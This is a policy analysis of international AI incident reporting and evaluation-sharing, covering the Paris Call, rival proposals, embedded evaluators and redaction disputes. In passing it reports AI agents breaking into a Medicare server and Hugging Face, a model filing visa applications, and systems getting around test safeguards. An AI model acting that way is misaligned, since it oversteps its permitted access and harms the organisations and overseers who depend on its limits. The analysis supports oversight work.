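The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

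Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also has four civil society groups and Japan's Sakana AI, which the Dutch list leaves out without explanation. The declaration is still open, so others may have joined since.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Neither official list includes Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. Only four of the International Network's ten members are on the Dutch list.

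The American government is absent from the Paris Call, so Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the government that oversees them. A warning under the Call about one of their models would therefore probably come directly from the company, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

### What the signers commit to

| Promise | What they commit to | What they only recognize or leave open |
|---|---|---|
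| Comparable evaluations | A common framework; publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format; a public repository | The International Network's role; what the repository will contain |
| Alerts | "Information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", in general terms | Aligned incident classes; timely sharing; whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Reporting lines inside companies that protect researchers |

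The promise on evaluations is fairly concrete. The repository "could" contain benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). But the text does not specify who will run the repository, when it will open, or who will decide which findings are sensitive. A standard format would be useful if it included the prompts and settings used for each score, because the Network's first exercise found that changing them can change a model's score.

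In April 2026, governments wanted to know how dangerous Claude Mythos Preview was. A commitment to publish non-sensitive findings would have changed little, because the British institute published a summary of its tests without such a commitment. Other governments lacked the transcripts and access to the model, and the Paris Call promises them neither. A government would most need the sensitive findings before acting, but for those the signers commit only to "reinforcing technical cooperation".

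Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A developer could withhold a new model from a foreign institute, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1, and still claim to have kept this commitment. Macron's summary was stronger than the text. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he said participants had committed to better independent and public assessments of the most advanced models.

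The section on alerts calls rapid alert systems "essential", but none of the signers promises to build one. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on incident classes, sharing timely information, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet agreed that a new mechanism is needed.

The text is better on what an alert should cover. It names "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". Stolen frontier model weights would fit that description before anyone used them, whereas the laws in California and New York require no report until someone is hurt. The signers want to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements, which would work for stolen weights. But response teams would need a new category of incident before they could share a case like the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed.

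Governments' clearest commitment in the declaration is that employees and others with reasonable grounds should be able to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Some signatories already have an online channel for whistleblowers, which the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025.

This protection will be hard to extend to the people who know most, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff mostly work in the United States. A British office could accept a tip from an engineer in San Francisco and keep her name secret, but it could not stop her employer from firing her if the company found out. Even so, insiders may be the declaration's best source of warnings, because they can report a problem even if their managers think it is too minor.

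### The Medicare breach under the Paris text

OpenAI signed the Paris Call less than two months after Australia made the Medicare breach public. The breach is a good case for applying the five questions to the Call's text, although Australia is on neither list of signatories.

The trigger for an alert is a "serious" AI control incident, but the text does not define "serious". An agent that breaks into a government server looks like an AI control incident, but OpenAI's first email called the matter a "security vulnerability", and a company that saw it that way could still conclude that no alert was due.

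The declaration covers reports from companies to governments, between governments and between companies. It names no contact points, so another report could be emailed to the same public inbox.

The text sets no deadline and uses only words such as "timely" and "rapid". OpenAI could have argued that its notice was timely even though it came at least 29 days after the company recorded the breach.

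The declaration does not give anyone the job of checking incident reports. Its independent evaluators test models and do not investigate incidents. The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, as does the Dutch version. The Canadian version has the same sentence without the word "verification". Even the full Dutch text contains nothing more on the subject.

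The declaration also leaves what happens next mostly open. It mentions "collective responses" but gives nobody the task of organising them. Developers do commit to having ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This adds to rules for released products, which may not cover internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The text lets each developer decide when to shut a model down.

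### Does a voluntary text need teeth?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that the signers set no shared limits on risk. However, a voluntary text can win early support from governments and companies that would spend years negotiating a binding one. Three more governments joined the list of signers within a day, and two of the three leading American developers signed.

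That reply is a better defence of voluntary texts in general than of the Paris Call. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Paris Call cites as groundwork. Those commitments were also voluntary, but they had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say which risks it would consider intolerable. Several companies did so on time, while others were late or published nothing, and outsiders could tell which companies had met the deadline.

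The Paris Call sets no deadlines, so a signatory could do nothing for a year without missing one. The signers could fix this without a treaty by naming a contact point in each country and setting a deadline for a first, incomplete notice. The Seoul example also suggests that Google and Meta stayed away for reasons other than the Call's voluntary format, though the public record does not make either company's reasons clear.

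### Three other routes

| Proposal | Sponsor | Timetable | Incidents | Evaluations | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Finland and Norway | None | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Mandatory tests before release; independent evaluators | Possible international body that meets when models reach set capability levels |
| Manchester Compact | United Kingdom | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Disclosure of incidents | Independent checks | Disclosure of risks |
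| Global framework on AI risks | UN Secretary-General | Within a year of November 2026 | Not specified | Independent oversight | Not specified |

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the September Call. It began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the President of the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later the total was 21 countries (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were missing at the launch (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*).

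*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the full text of the call, refers to recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and into real-world systems. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was among the first signatories on 21 September. His office had heard about the Medicare breach about two days earlier, and he told the public three days later.

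The September Call is much firmer on testing than the Paris Call. It calls for mandatory tests before release and enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. But no company has signed it, so it only makes demands of them, whereas the Paris Call includes weaker promises from some companies. Only five of the 20 countries on the September Call's launch list of supporters were also on the Paris Call's list of 10 November.

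The September Call's most original idea is an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This would be an early warning in the strict sense, because governments would meet before a model had harmed anyone. The institution would depend on comparable tests, which the Paris Call's evaluation framework could supply, so the two proposals fit together. However, the September Call only asks UN members to "explore" such an institution and leaves the thresholds to be set later.

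After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office announced it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), with four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

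Disclosures of risks as well as incidents could include dangerous test results and stolen weights. The G20 would also bring in the United States, China, India and South Korea, none of which is on the Paris list. But the G20 works by consensus, and President Trump spoke out against global AI rules less than two weeks before Burnham's announcement. Britain may have to choose between a detailed compact and one that the United States will accept. A short agreement on contact points and first notices would have the best chance of acceptance, because it would not restrict anyone's research.

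The UN proposal has the most ambitious timetable. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The idea has some support in the industry. The article *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »* reports that leaders of three large AI companies had briefed the UN Security Council, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for global regulation.

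A UN framework could reach more countries, since nearly all are members, including many that have no AI institute and no way to test a frontier model. Independent overseers could also do the checking that the Paris Call lacks, if they had access to models and logs. Whether a year is enough depends on how much governments try to settle. They adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl, but it dealt only with telling other countries about accidents. Negotiators on the pandemic agreement have already missed one deadline for its annex on sharing pathogen samples, which involves money and control over valuable material. A UN text limited to incident notices would resemble the nuclear convention, but also requiring access to models would cause the same kind of dispute as the annex.

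Smaller arrangements may produce results sooner. On 12 November Britain and Norway, both signatories of the Paris Call, agreed to explore closer work between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers sharing good practice on security and testing, partly through the two countries' cybersecurity agencies, and exchanging knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. It creates no legal obligations and does not mention incident reports but, unlike the Paris Call, it names the offices that are supposed to talk to each other.

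## What the cases share and what blocks the sharing of frontier model information

Britain and Norway answered part of one of the five questions by naming the offices that should talk to each other. The table lists the answers for all nine cases.

| Case | What triggers a report | Who tells whom | How fast | Who checks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | An actual or likely release that could matter to another country | The state to the IAEA and affected states | "Forthwith" | Nobody has a right to inspect | Fuller data; no penalty for silence |
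| Disease outbreaks | Two "yes" answers out of four, or a listed disease | The state to WHO | 24 hours, once officials finish their assessment | WHO can demand answers but not entry | Advice and help; sometimes a declared emergency |
| Aviation | An accident or serious incident | The country where it happened to those that registered, designed, built or operated the aircraft | "With a minimum of delay" | Investigators from all those countries | A public report; replies to recommendations within 90 days |
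| Cybersecurity (the EU's NIS2) | A significant incident | The organisation to its national authority, which tells affected countries | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | The national authority | Advice to the victim and warnings to others |
| AI reporting laws | Mostly harm; under the EU's voluntary Code, also stolen weights | The developer to an EU or state authority | 24 hours to 15 days | Mostly the authority that receives the report | Possible fines; no duty to tell other countries |
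| Joint model tests | Nothing; institutes plan the tests | Institutes tell each other by choice | No deadline | The other institutes, using code and logs | Better methods and published results |
| The 2026 break-ins (Medicare) | The developer's own judgement | OpenAI to the Australian agency | 83 days | The agency, then a government review | An apology and 18 recommendations |
| US-China channel | "AI incidents", undefined | Each government to the other, through unnamed offices | Not public | Not public | Not public |
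| Paris Call | "Serious" incidents and precursor signals, undefined | Nobody has to tell anyone | "Timely" | Nobody | "Collective responses" with no organiser |

None of the five AI arrangements requires a government to warn another government. The binding duties in AI require developers to report to regulators, and most of them apply only after someone has been harmed.

Fixed deadlines are most common where the recipient has power over the sender, as a regulator has over a company. Governments that report on themselves have mostly agreed to terms like "forthwith" instead, apart from the 24-hour deadline in the health regulations.

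Outside checks are rare even in the older systems. In AI, government institutes have closely checked one another's work only in the joint tests. Nobody has yet shown that governments can check each other's claims about a model that its developer keeps secret.

### Companies hold the evidence

Most of what a government would want to know about a frontier model is in the developer's logs, test results and training records, much of which developers treat as trade secrets. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting "embedded" evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, see some of this information. Both companies kept the right to remove material from what the evaluators publish.

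For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic provided data on its training runs and computing power, test scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing part of the research.

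Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

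On 27 November, a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, dated 4 December, White (2026) wrote on the company's behalf that the redacted material is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

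Private evidence can change the conclusions outsiders reach. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. After reading that version, METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A foreign government that relied on the public version would have had no reason to suspect this until November.

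The terms of access differ between the evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (November assessment) | Extensive internal data, and staff interviews | Any non-public information | That redactions were made, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six staff over four months | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
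| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, for six weeks | Non-public information, and every result on internal-only models | What access it asked for and did not get, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow Apollo to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

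The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for early warning. An internal research model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face. If Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found similar behaviour in such a model now, it could not publish the result. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms don't mention a government.

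Deeper access also seems to bring more redaction. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier METR review entirely but removed nothing from it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). That review used only the company's internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on much more sensitive data. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with access similar to a staff member's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require some redactions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

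The best remedy is probably tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and a few trusted bodies get the full evidence. METR (2026) did a version of this early in the year, when it read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the redactions for the public version. A law could require developers to give the full version to one public body in their home country. That body would then decide what other governments need. Without such a law, a developer can choose a reader it trusts and refuse everyone else.

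Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, so the top tier has to stay small. Suppose every recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is 18% for ten recipients, the number of members in the International Network, and 64% for fifty. Real recipients differ a lot, and one careless ministry could matter more than nine careful ones. But Anthropic's caution about who sees its training data is reasonable even if every reader is honest.

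### Results that could help an attacker

Governments also have secrets. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. A tester who got a model to explain part of a nuclear weapon's design could therefore not freely email the transcript to a colleague in Nairobi. Weaker legal restrictions apply to a transcript in which a model gives working instructions for making a toxin. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both commercial sensitivity and usefulness to malicious actors as reasons for not publishing all of the company's safety information.

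Intelligence agencies handle this with a "tear line". The part of a report above the line contains the sources and methods. The part below it repeats the conclusion in a form that officials can give to people without a security clearance. A tear-line notice about a frontier model could look like this:

- Above the line: the prompts, the transcripts, and an expert's view of which steps would work.
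- Below the line: the model and version, the type of danger, whether the safeguards on the public product stop it, and what the recipient should do by when.

The lower part would be enough for a country to restrict the model in its hospitals or ask the developer questions, but not to convince a sceptical minister to block a popular product, because the proof is above the line. Writing it takes time, since someone with a clearance has to decide what is safe to include. Governments would do better to agree on the template before they need it.

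Developers can sometimes share a tool instead of sensitive information. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, announced that they had built a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. They reported 96% accuracy in early tests, and Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum. Other developers can build a similar filter without learning what the agency found in its classified tests of Anthropic's model.

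### When silence pays

Reporting can also harm the country or company that does it. Other countries suspended flights from South Africa after it reported Omicron, and a developer that reports a break-in may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, model a government's decision whether to report an outbreak as a game. The government has private but imperfect evidence of the outbreak. If it reports, it may receive medical help, but other countries may restrict trade. Staying silent may avoid the restrictions, but the disease may spread and others may find out.

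A simplified version with invented figures shows how the choice works. Reporting costs a state 100 in lost trade and brings aid worth 20, so its net cost is 80. Concealment costs nothing if nobody discovers it and 200 if somebody does. With *C* for the cost of reporting, *A* for the aid, *D* for the loss after discovery and *q* for the chance of discovery, the state gains by reporting when

$$qD > C - A, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{C-A}{D} = \frac{80}{200} = 40\%$$

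If the chance of discovery is 25%, a government loses 50 on average by staying silent and 80 by reporting, so one that cared only about these figures would not report.

| Change | Net cost of reporting | Loss if discovered | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| Milder restrictions, so reporting costs 50 | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| Aid rises to 60 | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| The loss after discovery doubles | 80 | 400 | 20% |
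| Harsher restrictions, so reporting costs 140 | 120 | 200 | 60% |

Better detection raises the chance of discovery without changing the 40% threshold. If outside monitors raise that chance from 25% to 50%, the state loses 100 on average by staying silent, so it reports. Milder restrictions would also lead it to report, without any new monitoring, because they would lower the threshold to 15%, below the existing 25% chance of discovery. This approach is attractive for AI because outside detection is poor and governments can at least decide how they treat a country that warns them.

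Malani and Laxminarayan add two complications. A more accurate test at home may not lead to more reporting, because other countries take a report based on it more seriously and may respond with harsher restrictions, as in the last row. And restrictions can encourage reporting if they also fall on silent countries that others merely suspect. In the example, if suspicion alone costs a silent state 30, reporting pays once the chance of discovery is above about 29%:

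$$\frac{80-30}{200-30} \approx 0.29$$

The danger is that innocent countries pay too.

The same arithmetic suggests that New York's fines for failing to report are too low to do much alone. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business. If it hides the incident and someone finds out, it loses the same $10 million plus a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation. It therefore gains by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 91%. A $30 million fine would lower that threshold to 25%. But if the state kept the report confidential, so that reporting cost only $1 million, the threshold would fall to 9% even with the existing fine. Anger over the cover-up would add to the loss after discovery, perhaps by much more than the fine.

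Confidentiality and protection from punishment are therefore the best remedies, and aviation and cybersecurity already use both. They should cover the act of reporting and honest mistakes, but not recklessness, or a developer could escape responsibility for anything by reporting it. They also need to be backed by a duty to report. In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, the chair of the British parliament's science committee wrote to the minister for AI, still asking what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

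None of this helps if the sender doesn't know what happened. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for 54 days, so during that time it had no decision to make about reporting it. The model also leaves out how much a reporting state gains from early help. That gain can be large in an epidemic, but it may be small for a frontier model, since the developer usually understands the problem better than any foreign government that might offer help.

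### Rivals and export rules

Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. A foreign government could give its own companies the same help by passing them a safety report. A similar worry exists outside AI, where China's rule on reporting software flaws has drawn suspicion.

Sharing with allies can raise similar doubts. In the same letter to the British minister, the committee's chair asked what stopped commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Matt Clifford had taken a senior role there while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. The letter contains no allegation of a leak, but another developer could reasonably ask the same question before giving its secrets to British officials.

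A warning can leave out most of what a rival would want, as the imagined message to Beijing about the blackout did. Leaving information out works better for incidents than for evaluations, because a full evaluation report largely describes what the model can do. The recipient can also promise to use the information only for safety, but if it breaks that promise, the sender can do little except send less next time.

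Export controls add a legal risk. Under American rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export, even within the United States. Published information is generally exempt, but the details a foreign institute would most want are usually unpublished. It is unclear how much of an evaluation report would count as controlled technology. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models gives company lawyers a reason to be careful.

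The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, offers a good precedent for fixing this. In 2013 it added technology for developing "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product, and in December 2017 the group exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Governments could write a similar exemption for notices of AI incidents, limited to what a recipient needs to protect itself. The Wassenaar group, which does not include China, decides by consensus and has Russia as a member, so the United States and its allies would probably have to write the exemption into their own laws.

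### Checking a notice from abroad

A government that receives a redacted report has to decide whether to trust it. A common solution is a neutral intermediary that sees the evidence and vouches for the conclusion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and would fail the independence test for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

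Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its most important findings on Anthropic. In November METR publicly disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that it can criticise its host. But the objection about authority still applies, because Amodei's promise is voluntary and a company that disliked a report could decline to commission the next one.

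Access at OpenAI is narrower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements and thinks well of the evaluators, but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. This right should be a minimum condition for any intermediary, because it at least lets a foreign government know whether a test found no problems or was never run.

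Attackers also target intermediaries. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that held secrets from several developers would attract more capable attackers.

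*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more basic objection. Auditors can verify a claim only if it is definite enough to be true or false, but AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about safety, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An intermediary's verdict is therefore mostly expert judgement, and other researchers cannot use secret evidence to develop better methods. This is a strong argument for publishing more, but intermediaries are still needed because some evidence, such as a working recipe for a toxin, should stay secret under any standard.

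METR, a Californian non-profit, will not look neutral to China, which has little reason to accept its findings about an American model. The United States would likewise not accept a Chinese institute's findings about a Chinese model. After an accident, the two governments could each name a few engineers to examine the same logs at the developer's office, as foreign investigators do after an air crash. They would need to agree on this beforehand, and it would be much harder for a model than for an aircraft because the logs may contain other customers' data and the developer's methods.

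Cryptography offers a small improvement that takes little effort. A developer can run its full report through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Changing one comma in the report would produce a different string, and nobody can reconstruct a long report from the string. An inspector who obtains the report a year later can confirm that the developer hasn't rewritten it since publishing the string, but not that the report was true.

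### Governments without testers

A government cannot use a report, however complete and honest, if it has no staff to read it. Even New York has only begun to staff its new office. Six people from METR now study one company full-time, which is more than many governments could assign to all frontier models together.

Putting the recommended action first in a warning can reduce this problem. A hospital's IT department can search its logs for an address without understanding how the agent works. For harder questions, several small countries could share a team of analysts, or an international body could lend them one. Governments made a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents in 1986, when they adopted a convention on assistance alongside the one on notification. For AI, the experts would have to come mostly from a few institutes and companies, which may be busy with the same incident.

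Governments can also share methods without sharing results. Test code, scoring rules and guides to reading transcripts reveal little about any particular model, so the objections about trade secrets, liability and classification mostly don't apply. Britain plans to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to *USA*, a parliamentary question and answer of 3 December (Reed and Elmore, 2026). Sharing methods is the easiest kind of cooperation to start, and the joint tests showed that it improves results.

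But shared tests are only useful to a government that can access the model. With good tests and enough computers, Kenya could evaluate a Chinese or French model whose weights anyone can download, without having to trust anyone's summary. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, Kenya could test the public version and compare its scores with those of other institutes. To learn about an unreleased model or a recent break-in, it would still need to be told by the developer or by a government with access to the developer's evidence.
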